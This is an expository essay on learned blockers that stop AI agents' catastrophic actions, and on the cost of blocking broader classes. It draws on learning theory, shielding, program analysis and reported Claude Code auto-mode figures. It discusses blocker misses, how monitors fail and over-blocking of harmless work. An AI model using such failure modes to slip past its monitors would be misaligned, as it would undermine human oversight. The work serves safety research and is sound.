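# Blocking a Broader Class of Actions than the Catastrophic Ones: Ease of Learning and the Cost of Over-Caution

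## Catastrophic actions, blockers and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a program that acts on the world, for example by running commands on a computer, moving a robot arm or steering a car. Some of its possible actions may be so harmful that they must never happen. One safeguard is a blocker, a second program that checks every action the agent proposes and stops those it classifies as dangerous. The blocker is a classifier, meaning that it sorts its inputs into classes, usually after training on labelled examples. When it stops an action, the agent takes a fallback action instead, such as waiting, trying something else or asking a person.

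A perfect blocker would stop every disastrous action and nothing else, but that is hard to learn and more than safety requires. A blocker that stops a broader, simpler class of actions protects just as well, provided the class includes every disastrous action. However, it also stops some harmless actions. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much simpler the broader class is and how useful the lost actions were to the agent.

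Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built a system to block catastrophic actions by agents learning to play Atari games. At first, a person saw the current situation and the agent's proposed action at each step. If the action would be catastrophic in that situation, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The system stored every pair of situation and action, labeled as blocked or not blocked, and the team trained a neural network on this data to imitate the person's decisions. The network then permanently replaced the person.

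The person has to hand over at some point, because an agent of this kind may need 100 million steps of practice. People are also poor at blocking dangerous actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that it paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one of the permission prompts each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and Anthropic's blocker stopped 937 of them.

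The fallback, meaning what happens after an action is blocked, needs as much thought as the blocking. Saunders and colleagues replaced blocked actions with a fixed safe action in one game and made the agent choose again in another. In Claude Code, the agent looks for a safer route, and a person takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These approaches all assume that a safe fallback exists, but even stopping can be unsafe, as when a car stops suddenly in fast traffic.

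Computer scientists who work on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, use something similar to a blocker called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe shields placed either before the agent, where they give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where they correct unsafe choices. They ask for minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. *Follow the STARs* (2025) applies much the same standard. Shields this precise require a written specification of what must not happen and at least a coarse model of how the environment responds. A learned blocker is for cases where nobody can write these down, and minimum interference may be too strict a requirement in those cases.

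### What counts as catastrophic

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. An overseer can tolerate a car that drives slowly while it learns, but not one that hits a pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian also meets another common definition of a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once.

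Not everyone would count it as catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, also defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. But ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the destruction of all life on Earth as its example of a catastrophe, and calls a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian "undesirable, but not catastrophic". The two definitions are nearly identical but cover very different sets of behaviour. Somebody has to decide which behaviours count as catastrophic, and that decision determines how much a blocker has to catch.

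Once somebody has decided what counts as catastrophic, the catastrophic set C contains every pair of situation and action that is in fact catastrophic. It contains pairs because the same action can be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. A catastrophic action need not look alarming when it is taken. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The action that belongs in C is the one after which no later choice can save the car, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Driving also involves an easier kind of catastrophe, which a change of course just beforehand is enough to prevent. Saunders and colleagues kept to this kind, which they call "locally avoidable".

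### Policy, reward and value

The agents in this literature mostly learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical score. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. To compare policies one adds up the rewards each would collect, and later rewards usually count for less. In symbols, the discounted total is

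R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. The value of a policy is the total it can expect to earn, averaged over whatever chance puts in its way.

A blocker removes some of the policies available to the agent. Removing the best of them is desirable if it was catastrophic, but if it was harmless, the agent has to use a policy of lower value, and the difference in value is the loss from over-blocking.

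### Misses, false positives and the base rate

A blocker can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a catastrophic action that it lets through. A false positive is a harmless action that it stops. The false-negative rate is the share of all catastrophic actions that the blocker lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless actions that it stops.

Most classifiers output a score, and their designers choose the threshold above which the blocker stops an action. Lowering the threshold widens the class of blocked actions, which reduces misses but increases false positives. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn its task.

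Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the tradeoff between the two kinds of error with figures from a two-stage blocker in daily use. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged and allows some of them. With both stages running, false positives fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. The miss rates are rough, since they are based on 52 real dangerous actions, and many of those, such as deleting a shared copy of some code, fall well short of catastrophe. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which one in a thousand is dangerous. At those rates, the counts are as follows.

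| | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, let through | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 934 | 66 | 84,915 | 914,085 |
| Both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 995,004 |

With the fast filter alone, about 99 of every 100 stopped actions are harmless. With both stages, 83 of every 100 still are. These figures are high largely because the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, is low, so they don't mean that the blocker is bad at its job. When nearly everything an agent proposes is harmless, even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous actions.

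The base rate of catastrophes can also change as the agent learns. In Saunders and colleagues' version of the game Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic while a person was overseeing the agent. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the figure was about one in 100,000. Even at the lower rate, the agent would attempt about a thousand catastrophic actions over 100 million steps, and a blocker that missed 1% of them would let about ten through. Letting none through would require a miss rate far below one in a thousand.

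### A car with a speed cap

A self-driving car might have a blocker that stops any action that would bring it above 20 miles per hour. This cap is the same everywhere, even though the speed that is dangerous varies by location.

It depends first on who is nearby. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), a study of American crashes, puts a struck pedestrian's average risk of death at 10% when the impact speed is 24.1 miles per hour, 50% at 40.6 and 90% at 54.6. A 70-year-old runs about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck 11.8 miles per hour faster. It also depends on the road and the load. Stopping distances at least double on a wet road, according to *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in The Highway Code, the official British guidance for drivers. A heavier car also takes longer to stop.

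In this example, call a speed dangerous if the car could not stop in time for a person in its path and would more likely than not kill them. Let d(s) be the lowest dangerous speed in situation s, and let v be the speed the car would reach if it took the proposed action. The catastrophic set C contains every situation-action pair for which v is at least d(s). The blocked class B contains every pair for which v is above 20 miles per hour. We want B to contain C, which it does if d(s) is above 20 in every situation. Judging by the crash figures, this condition seems to hold by a comfortable margin, since the average risk of death is only 10% even at 24.1 miles per hour.

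The harmless remainder is the part of B outside C, which is all the driving above 20 but below d(s), such as driving at fifty miles per hour on a dry, empty road. Blocking B rules out that driving, but the blocker only needs to read the speedometer. To stop exactly C, it would have to judge the weather, the brakes, the weight in the boot and the age of the person at the kerb.

The example also depends on how C is defined. If C includes every action that might kill someone, a cap of 20 no longer blocks all of C, and only a cap close to zero would. Real speed limits also allow some driving that could kill someone. On its *Speed limits* page, the British government warns drivers that the limit is an absolute maximum and that driving at that speed isn't safe in all conditions.

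Lawyers have long argued about the same choice. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, with a standard, such as "no faster than is reasonable". A rule is easy to apply because only one fact matters, but it is both overinclusive (it forbids some harmless conduct) and underinclusive (it permits some harmful conduct). A blocker built for catastrophes can tolerate overinclusion but not underinclusion, so its designers set the limit low. Korobkin adds that overinclusion does little harm when the forbidden conduct was not worth much. For example, a park that bans all litter also bans apple cores, which would rot harmlessly, but taking an apple core home is little trouble.

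### Two measures of success, and two conditions

In the formal version of the problem, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what it observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. A judge, who may be a person, can tell whether a transcript is catastrophic. During training, the designers can consult the judge, even about transcripts they have made up, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is acting in the real world, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure. Safety is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, usefulness by the total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

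A blocker is, in effect, a stand-in for the judge that is fast enough to use live. When it misses a catastrophic action, the number of catastrophes rises, and when it blocks a safe one, the agent's reward falls. Neither number is much use alone, since a car that never leaves the garage causes no catastrophes but also earns no reward.

The set-up assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This would be false if the judge judged only outcomes, because a sufficiently hostile environment can produce a terrible outcome no matter what the agent chooses. The judge therefore has to evaluate the agent's decisions, and a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous choice in circumstances it could fairly be expected to handle. The agent has to match only the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, rather than the best policy overall.

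ARC reaches a similar pair of requirements using different reasoning. It considers a powerful AI engineering assistant that must never propose a catastrophic design, such as a doomsday device. ARC imagines training the assistant with a catastrophe detector, assuming that running the detector on every later output would take too many resources. It sets two conditions. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic output the assistant might produce, and there must be a useful assistant that almost never triggers the detector. ARC says it does not yet know how to build a detector that meets both conditions.

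The first condition requires only a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe, so B need not contain all of C. The second allows the detector to block an enormous number of harmless actions, so long as a useful agent can do its work without them. A car capped at 20 can deliver groceries around a town and rarely trigger its blocker, although the blocker forbids most of what cars can safely do. The same blocker on an ambulance would fail the second condition, because an ambulance needs to go faster to do its work. Widening the blocked class makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, so the case for blocking broadly depends on finding classes and tasks for which both can hold.

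## Why a broader class can be easier to learn

An agent rarely needs every harmless action. Take one policy that avoids the catastrophic situation-action pairs, C, and has close to the highest value possible for a policy that avoids them. Let G be the set of pairs this policy uses. The blocked class B must contain all of C and nothing in G, so that the policy stays available. B can include or exclude any other pair.

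A learner that aims for C has one right answer, while a learner that aims for any suitable B has 1,024 if ten harmless pairs lie outside G, because it may block or allow each of the ten. Since C is one of those answers, the looser task is never harder than the exact one, and it is easier whenever another answer is simpler than C. For the grocery car, G is driving around town at up to 20 miles per hour, so any speed cap from 20 up to the lowest dangerous speed is a right answer.

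Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to build such a class from rough knowledge. Suppose a person can estimate the value of every action (the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible), and no estimate is off by more than β. The blocker stops any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that situation. It never stops the best action, because errors of this size can make the best action look at most 2β worse than another. Every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best one.

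In one of their examples, set on a grid of squares, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and stepping into lava gives a penalty of 200. Estimates off by 49 would be useless for finding a route to the goal, but good enough to block every step into the lava. William Saunders similarly says in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that it is often easier to check that an action is safe than to specify the best one.

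### How much a gap is worth

The perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, gives a simple way to measure how much this freedom helps. A list of measurements represents each situation-action pair as a point in space. Suppose that every point is within distance R of the origin, and that a flat boundary through the origin separates C from G, with every point in either set at least γ from the boundary. The perceptron keeps a list of weights w, which starts at zero, and blocks a point x if the weighted sum w·x is positive. It adds x to w when it wrongly allows x, and subtracts x from w when it wrongly blocks x.

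To see why the mistakes must run out, let u be the arrow of length 1 that stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards C. Each correction increases w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ. Meanwhile w cannot grow quickly. Each correction adds at most R² to its squared length, because the perceptron only ever adds an arrow that points away from w or at right angles to it. After k mistakes w is therefore no longer than R√k, and since w·u cannot exceed the length of w,

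kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

For R = 1, the learner can make up to 10,000 mistakes when the gap γ is 0.01 and up to 100 when it is 0.1, regardless of the number of measurements. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) proves that when there are many measurements, no other learner can improve on R²/γ² by more than a constant factor.

Designers cannot change C, but they have some choice over G. If they settle for a less ambitious policy that stays further from danger, the gap between C and G widens and the blocker needs fewer corrections. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano hopes that important work leaves a wide gap, but whether it does is a separate question.

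The perceptron bound limits the total of both kinds of error, so all 100 mistakes could be catastrophic actions that the perceptron let through. It also doesn't limit when the last mistake can happen. Mistakes on made-up training examples do no harm, but the hundredth mistake might come years after the agent has started work.

Alon and colleagues study gaps for rules in general, not only flat boundaries. They treat a gap as a region where a rule is undefined and assume that the data never fall there. The difficulty of learning a family of rules depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), when some rule in the family fits the data perfectly, the number of examples needed grows as (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension,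 ε is the error rate the learner is allowed, and δ is the chance that it exceeds that rate. Because this holds with or without undefined regions, a gap reduces the number of examples needed only by lowering V.

Leaving some regions undefined can greatly lower V, the VC dimension of a family of rules. Alon and colleagues construct a family with undefined regions whose VC dimension is 1, which makes it very easy to learn. Any way of filling in those regions so that every rule labels every point makes the VC dimension infinite, and no learner can learn the completed family. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for learners that, like the perceptron, predict one example at a time. Requiring a complete boundary can therefore make an easy problem impossible. However, these families are mathematical constructions, and nobody has shown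 that real catastrophes resemble them.

A gap helps much less when the learner knows nothing else about the boundary. If it knows only that every point of C is at least γ away from every point of G, with n measurements and all points inside a ball of radius 1, Alon and colleagues show that the VC dimension grows like (1/γ)ⁿ. Doubling the gap divides this by roughly 2ⁿ, or about a thousand for ten measurements, but the VC dimension starts out so large that learning may still be hopeless. The perceptron's 100 mistakes depend on the flat boundary as much as on the gap. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) finds a threshold for one broad family of boundaries built from distances. A large enough gap makes learning possible in any space that has distances, but with a smaller gap it may be impossible.

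The gap also has to appear in what the classifier observes. A command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a company's customer records have very different consequences but may differ by only a few characters, so a classifier that sees only the text has almost nothing to tell them apart by. When the catastrophe is easy to see, few examples can be enough. Saunders and colleagues needed only 120 labelled catastrophes for their blocker in Pong.

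Training labels raise a further difficulty, because real agents do propose actions that lie between C and G, and a person labelling those actions has to choose a label. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study learning when an example can have more than one correct label. If the labels show which examples could go either way, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε. If each example comes with only one correct label, chosen however the labeller likes, the hardest families need about 1/ε² examples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100.

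The learner cannot distinguish a label that had to be "block" from one that was a free choice. This penalty is a worst case, since some families do not incur it. Still, it suggests that people who label actions for a blocker should have a third option, "either is fine", which was missing from the yes-or-no records in the Atari experiments.

### Learning without misses

To rule out misses, a learner has to treat the two errors differently. Suppose actions differ only in one number between 0 and 1, such as the force of a robot's grip, and every action above some unknown point t is catastrophic. The learner receives m correctly labeled actions drawn uniformly from this range and blocks everything above the highest safe one, or everything if none of them is safe.

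This blocker stops every catastrophic action, even with an unlucky sample, because the highest safe example cannot lie above t. Its only error is to block the harmless actions between that example and t. This region is longer than x only if all m samples miss the stretch of length x just below t, and the probability of that is (1 − x)^m. Integrating from 0 to t gives an average length of at most 1/(m + 1), so with 99 samples the blocker needlessly blocks at most 1% of the range on average.

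If a learner put its boundary halfway between the highest safe example and the lowest catastrophic one, the boundary would be off by about half as much on average, unless t is close to 0 or 1. But about half the time the boundary would be above t, and the blocker would let some catastrophic actions through.

The same idea works with several measurements. Suppose the robot is safe as long as each of d measurements, such as force and speed, stays between unknown lower and upper limits. The safe region is then a box. The learner draws the tightest box around the safe examples it has seen and blocks everything outside. That box lies inside the true one, so the learner again misses no unsafe actions.

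How many safe examples keep the false-positive rate below ε? Along each of the 2d sides of the true box, mark off a strip that holds a share ε/(2d) of the agent's harmless actions. If every strip contains an example, the tightest box reaches into all of them and wrongly blocks at most ε in total. The chance that m examples all avoid a particular strip is at most e^(−mε/(2d)), so the chance that any strip stays empty is at most 2d times that. Setting this equal to δ gives a sufficient number of examples:

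m = (2d/ε)·ln(2d/δ).

For two measurements (d = 2), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,750 examples. For twenty measurements it is about 27,000, so the number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of measurements.

*Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) shows when this method works. The learner sees only examples from an unknown set in a given family, and must choose a set from that family that lies entirely inside the unknown one. This is the blocker's problem if the unknown set is the set of safe actions. Natarajan proved that a modest number of examples is enough if and only if the family is not too large and is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two sets in the family is also in the family. The family then always has a smallest set that contains all the examples, and the learner can safely choose it.

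Boxes pass this test because the overlap of two boxes is itself a box. Discs fail it because two discs can overlap in a lens. If every safe example so far lies in that lens, either disc might be the true safe region. A learner that must choose a disc contained in both will leave out part of the lens, no matter how many examples it sees.

If the family is not closed under intersection, a blocker can still use a strategy from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Their never-wrong strategy keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers only where all of these rules agree. For a blocker, declining means blocking, so it allows an action only if every rule that still fits classes it as harmless. They prove that no other strategy guaranteed never to be wrong can answer more often,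 because a strategy that answers where two fitting rules disagree might go against the true rule.

This certainty can require many examples. With 1,000 candidate rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee requires about 69,600 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the classifier declines at most 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidate safe sets in a family closed under intersection, Natarajan's counting argument shows that about 990 safe examples are enough to keep the false-positive rate to 1% at the same confidence. The first number grows in proportion to the number of rules, while the second grows only with the logarithm of the number of safe sets.

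In general, the large number of examples needed to guarantee no misses cannot be reduced by much. Suppose exactly one of a thousand actions is catastrophic and nothing hints at which. Each safe example shows only that one action is safe, so the learner has to see nearly all of them. A blocker with no misses can be learned from few examples only if one safe example also shows that many other actions are safe.

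All of these guarantees assume that one rule in the family fits the truth perfectly. In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour drop that assumption and require less of the learner. Their main example is a spam filter that should almost never discard a real message. Swapping the two classes gives a blocker that should almost never miss a catastrophic action. The learner must keep misses below a share ε of all actions, and its share of false positives must be within ε of that of the best miss-free rule in the family.

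Applied to a blocker, their method would randomly relabel slightly less than half of the harmless examples as catastrophic, then run an ordinary learner. Blocking a harmless action then counts as only slightly worse than allowing it, while allowing a catastrophic action still counts as a full error. With ε = 0.01, allowing a catastrophic action counts 200 times as much as blocking a harmless one.

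Learning with almost no errors of one kind is no harder than learning without assumptions about the truth, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that it is much easier. They found an efficient method for learning rules of the form "spam if the message fits any one of these descriptions", on uniformly distributed data and with a learner that can ask for the label of any example. Nobody had found one for the ordinary version of that problem. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) calls this the first sign that the one-sided task may be easier. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) suggests simpler methods for practical use, such as giving one class of examples a heavy weight or using one of the two labels only where the classifier is most confident.

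A nonzero ε is a problem when the misses are catastrophes. An Atari agent may need 100 million steps, so ε would have to be below one in 100 million to expect less than one miss. The relabelling method would then need an ordinary learner accurate to within ε²/2, or 5 parts in 10¹⁷, and no realistic set of examples could support that. The result is good evidence that one-sided learning can be easier, but the method is impractical for a blocker that must never miss.

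### Program analysis

Computer scientists who check programs for faults have made the same trade for decades. No tool can flag all the programs that can go wrong, for instance by dividing by zero, and no others. If a division by zero is added to run after a program finishes, deciding whether that division ever happens means deciding whether the original program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Such questions are called undecidable.

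A tool can still be sound, meaning it never passes a program that has the fault, as long as its users accept false alarms. A common method is over-approximation, which replaces the set of things a program can do with a larger set that is easier to compute. Suppose x can be any whole number from −5 to 5, and the program computes y = x·x and then divides by y + 1. A simple tool tracks only the range of each variable. Two numbers between −5 and 5 can have any product from −25 to 25, so the tool concludes that y + 1 lies between −24 and 26. That range includes zero, so the tool raises an alarm.

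The alarm is false, since a square is never negative. But the computed range always includes every value the variable can take, so whenever the tool raises no alarm, the division is safe. Here, C is the set of faulty programs, B is the set the tool flags, and G is the set of programs that people need to write. A more precise tool would detect the square and pass this program, but it would need more computation. No sound tool that always gives an answer can avoid every false alarm. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite a flagged program in a form that passes, much as a blocked agent can look for another way to do its task.

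This is the clearest case for a broader class, because no algorithm can identify the exact class, but a few lines of arithmetic can identify a useful superset of it. The comparison with learned blockers is limited, though, because the tool has the full text of the program and rules of arithmetic that are certainly true, while a learned blocker has only examples and an assumption about what kind of rule produced them.

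### Where the argument breaks down

The class of all actions is the easiest to learn, but a system that blocks every action is useless. Similarly, El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier allowed to decline to answer can trivially avoid all errors by declining every time. Any claim that a broad class is easy to learn must therefore specify a set G of actions that fall outside the class.

A broader class is also not always simpler. Adding randomly chosen harmless actions to a simple C produces a superset that takes far longer to describe. A sensible learner can also end up with a more complex class. Suppose the true boundary is a single straight line, and the learner allows only what every line that fits the examples would allow. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that many lines then bound the allowed region, and that the number of these lines can grow with the number of examples.

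They also give a case in which this learner blocks everything. The harmless actions lie on one curved arc and the catastrophic ones on another, with the two arcs bulging towards each other. For any new point on the harmless arc, some straight line fits all the earlier examples and still puts that point on the catastrophic side. The learner therefore blocks every new harmless action, however many examples it has seen. The gap between C and G is wide, but the learner has no grounds for assuming that a gap exists. Given the gap's width, it could discard every line that passes too close to an example, which would solve the problem. Learning can be much easier on ordinary data. When the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of actions the learner declines to classify shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

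A worse failure occurs when the true boundary lies outside the family of rules the learner considers, because the learner then loses its guarantee against misses. Suppose the safe region is a disc and the learner draws the tightest box around its safe examples. As examples accumulate, the box grows until it nearly fills the square that encloses the disc. About 21% of that square lies outside the disc, in corners where every action is catastrophic, and the blocker allows those actions. More data makes this blocker more dangerous, and the problem can't be detected from the safe examples because they all fit inside the box. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases. A learner that may decline to answer can match the best rule in its family wherever it does answer, but that rule may itself miss catastrophes.

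The obvious remedy is to enlarge the family, but this can make the learner too cautious. At the extreme, the learner assumes nothing, and any finite set of actions might be the safe one. This family is closed under intersection, and the smallest set that fits the safe examples contains only those examples. Any action the learner has not seen could be catastrophic, so a learner that never allows a catastrophic action must block every unseen action or ask a person about it. To let the learner allow even one unseen action without asking, its designers have to assume something about the shape of C that the examples alone cannot establish.

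## How the blocked class is widened

The narrowest blocker is a list of known mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) record every situation-action pair that proves catastrophic when an agent tries it, and block exactly those pairs from then on. If the records are correct, the list never blocks a harmless action. But it cannot block a catastrophic action until some agent has taken it in the same situation.

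To save memory, they suggest replacing the list with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always detects stored items but occasionally flags items that were never stored. The resulting blocker also stops some harmless actions at random, which adds almost no protection. Extra blocking makes an agent safer only if it covers actions among which undiscovered catastrophes are likely, and designers have five main ways to target it.

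### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the classifier gives each pair of situation s and action a a danger score f(s, a) between 0 and 1. With threshold τ, the blocked class is

B = all pairs (s, a) with f(s, a) > τ.

The harmless actions that a lower τ adds to B are the ones the classifier rates as most similar to catastrophes, such as overtaking a cyclist with little room to spare. Designers can change τ at any time without retraining.

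However, lowering the threshold does little to stop catastrophic actions that the classifier scores as safe. The threshold has to be below 0.001 to stop a catastrophic action with a score of 0.001, and the blocker then also stops every harmless action with a higher score, which could be a fifth of all harmless actions.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) quantifies this dependence on the classifier for a related rule. An overseer gives each action a warning signal Δ, and the agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ. A safe baseline action is always available. Raising λ works like lowering a threshold, except that ruling out a very useful action takes a stronger signal. The agent causes no harm if λ is at least A/κ, where A is the most by which any action's usefulness exceeds the baseline's, and κ is the margin by which the signal separates harmful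 actions from the baseline.

Suppose A is 10, the baseline has a signal of 0, and every harmful action has a signal of at least 0.5. Then λ = 20 is enough. A harmless action with a stray signal of 0.1 loses 2 points, so the agent still takes it if it beats the baseline by more than 2 points. If the weakest signal on a harmful action is only 0.1, λ has to be 100. The same harmless action then loses 10 points, so the agent never takes it.

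### Widening the label

Designers can also change what the classifier learns by telling labellers to call more of its training examples dangerous. They might count doubtful cases as dangerous, for example by having three people label each action and treating it as dangerous if any one of them says so. Suppose each person misses 10% of catastrophic actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. All three then miss 0.1% of the catastrophic actions, while at least one of them flags 5.9% of the harmless ones. In practice, people tend to overlook the same well-disguised dangers, so all three would miss more than 0.1%. The harmless actions this rule adds to the dangerous class are mostly borderline cases, with some labelling mistakes.

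Another option is to mark a whole zone around each known catastrophe:

B = all pairs within distance r of some catastrophic pair.

For a robot arm, the labellers might mark every movement within half a metre of a person, which is far easier to judge than whether a movement would hurt someone. This zone includes every harmless movement near a person, such as handing over a cup. It also grows faster with its radius r when more measurements describe an action. Doubling r multiplies the volume around a single catastrophe by 4 with two measurements and by 1,024 with ten.

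Widening the label can help where lowering the threshold cannot, because the classifier learns a different and often simpler boundary. But someone still has to think of the zone to block, so the label won't cover kinds of catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

### Blocking the unfamiliar

A low danger score means little if the classifier's training data contained nothing like the action. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a well-known parable about an army's neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The army needed a classifier that could detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask a human about such cases.

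A common remedy is to train several classifiers on the same data from different random starting points, and to block an action if any of them scores it above the threshold:

B = all pairs (s, a) for which the highest of f₁(s, a), …, fₙ(s, a) is above τ.

This is a practical version of El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of allowing an action only if every rule that fits the data calls it harmless. Neural networks can represent far too many such rules to check them all, so the n classifiers serve as a sample. The harmless actions they block are those that the data would allow a rule to call either harmless or harmful. The weakness is that the sample may be too uniform. If all five networks in a group have learned to measure brightness, they will agree and all be wrong.

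Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set contains the true label about 95% of the time, and a blocker could stop any action whose set includes "dangerous". They judge this insufficient when a single error could be disastrous. The guarantee also assumes, roughly, that new cases resemble old ones, which is least likely to be true of unfamiliar actions.

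A blocker can instead use a pessimistic estimate, the highest risk consistent with the evidence. If an action has been safe in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After ten safe trials this is 26%. A blocker that tolerates a risk of 1% blocks the action until it has seen 299 safe trials, so it blocks rare actions however safe they are.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields built on pessimistic estimates of how the environment responds to actions with shields built on best-guess estimates. Both kinds of estimate come from samples. The pessimistic shields kept the agent safer than the designers required, but with few samples its reward was well below what was possible. With more samples, its reward rose almost to the level reached with a shield built on an exact model of the environment. With best-guess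 shields, the agent often earned high rewards early on, but it frequently failed the safety requirement with small and moderate samples.

Pessimism decreases only if data keep arriving, and an action that the blocker always stops produces no data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces this problem with a shield that updates while the agent learns. The agent has to try some of the blocked actions to find out which are harmless, and trying them reduces safety. Designers can avoid this trade-off by getting the data from another source, such as a simulator.

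### Permitting only what resembles approved examples

Designers can describe what is acceptable and block everything else, instead of describing what is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out this idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the website Arbital. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest concept that fits is "odd numbers". "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as conservative as possible, but it is no longer simple and would reject every new number.

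A conservative concept is a rule that is fairly simple and, among the simple rules, accepts as few things as possible. As a blocker, this becomes

B = everything outside A, where A is the smallest simple set that contains the approved examples.

The tightest box around a set of safe examples is a conservative concept if "simple" means "shaped like a box".

Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it used the simplest concept that separates the two groups, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap to make and nothing in the training examples rules them out. If it used the smallest possible concept, it could not make any screwdrivers, because it could never copy one of its 10,000 examples exactly. They want something in between, and suggest limiting the concept to things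 that are unambiguously screwdrivers. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the intuition corresponds to one definite concept.

The main advantage of blocking everything unfamiliar is that nobody has to list the dangers. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes burritos. If its makers show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and label it bad, the AI may still not learn that ricin is bad. If it stays close to the safe burritos it has seen, it avoids every poison, including those its makers never thought of. This works only if the AI compares the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

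Yudkowsky applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys the ingredients and cooks them, even if it could assemble the burrito molecule by molecule. If an unusual step would be much better, the AI can flag it and ask a person. This matters because a conservative blocker stops nearly everything new, including methods that are better and perfectly safe.

Readers of the article asked how this differs from an ordinary classifier with unequal penalties. One proposed training a simple classifier that treats wrongly approving something as 100 times worse than wrongly rejecting it. Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar summary because the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A 100-fold penalty has no effect on poisoned burritos if the training examples contain none. In another exchange on Arbital, a reader suggested making the thing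 most likely to be a burrito, given uncertainty about what the word means. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as a conservative concept.

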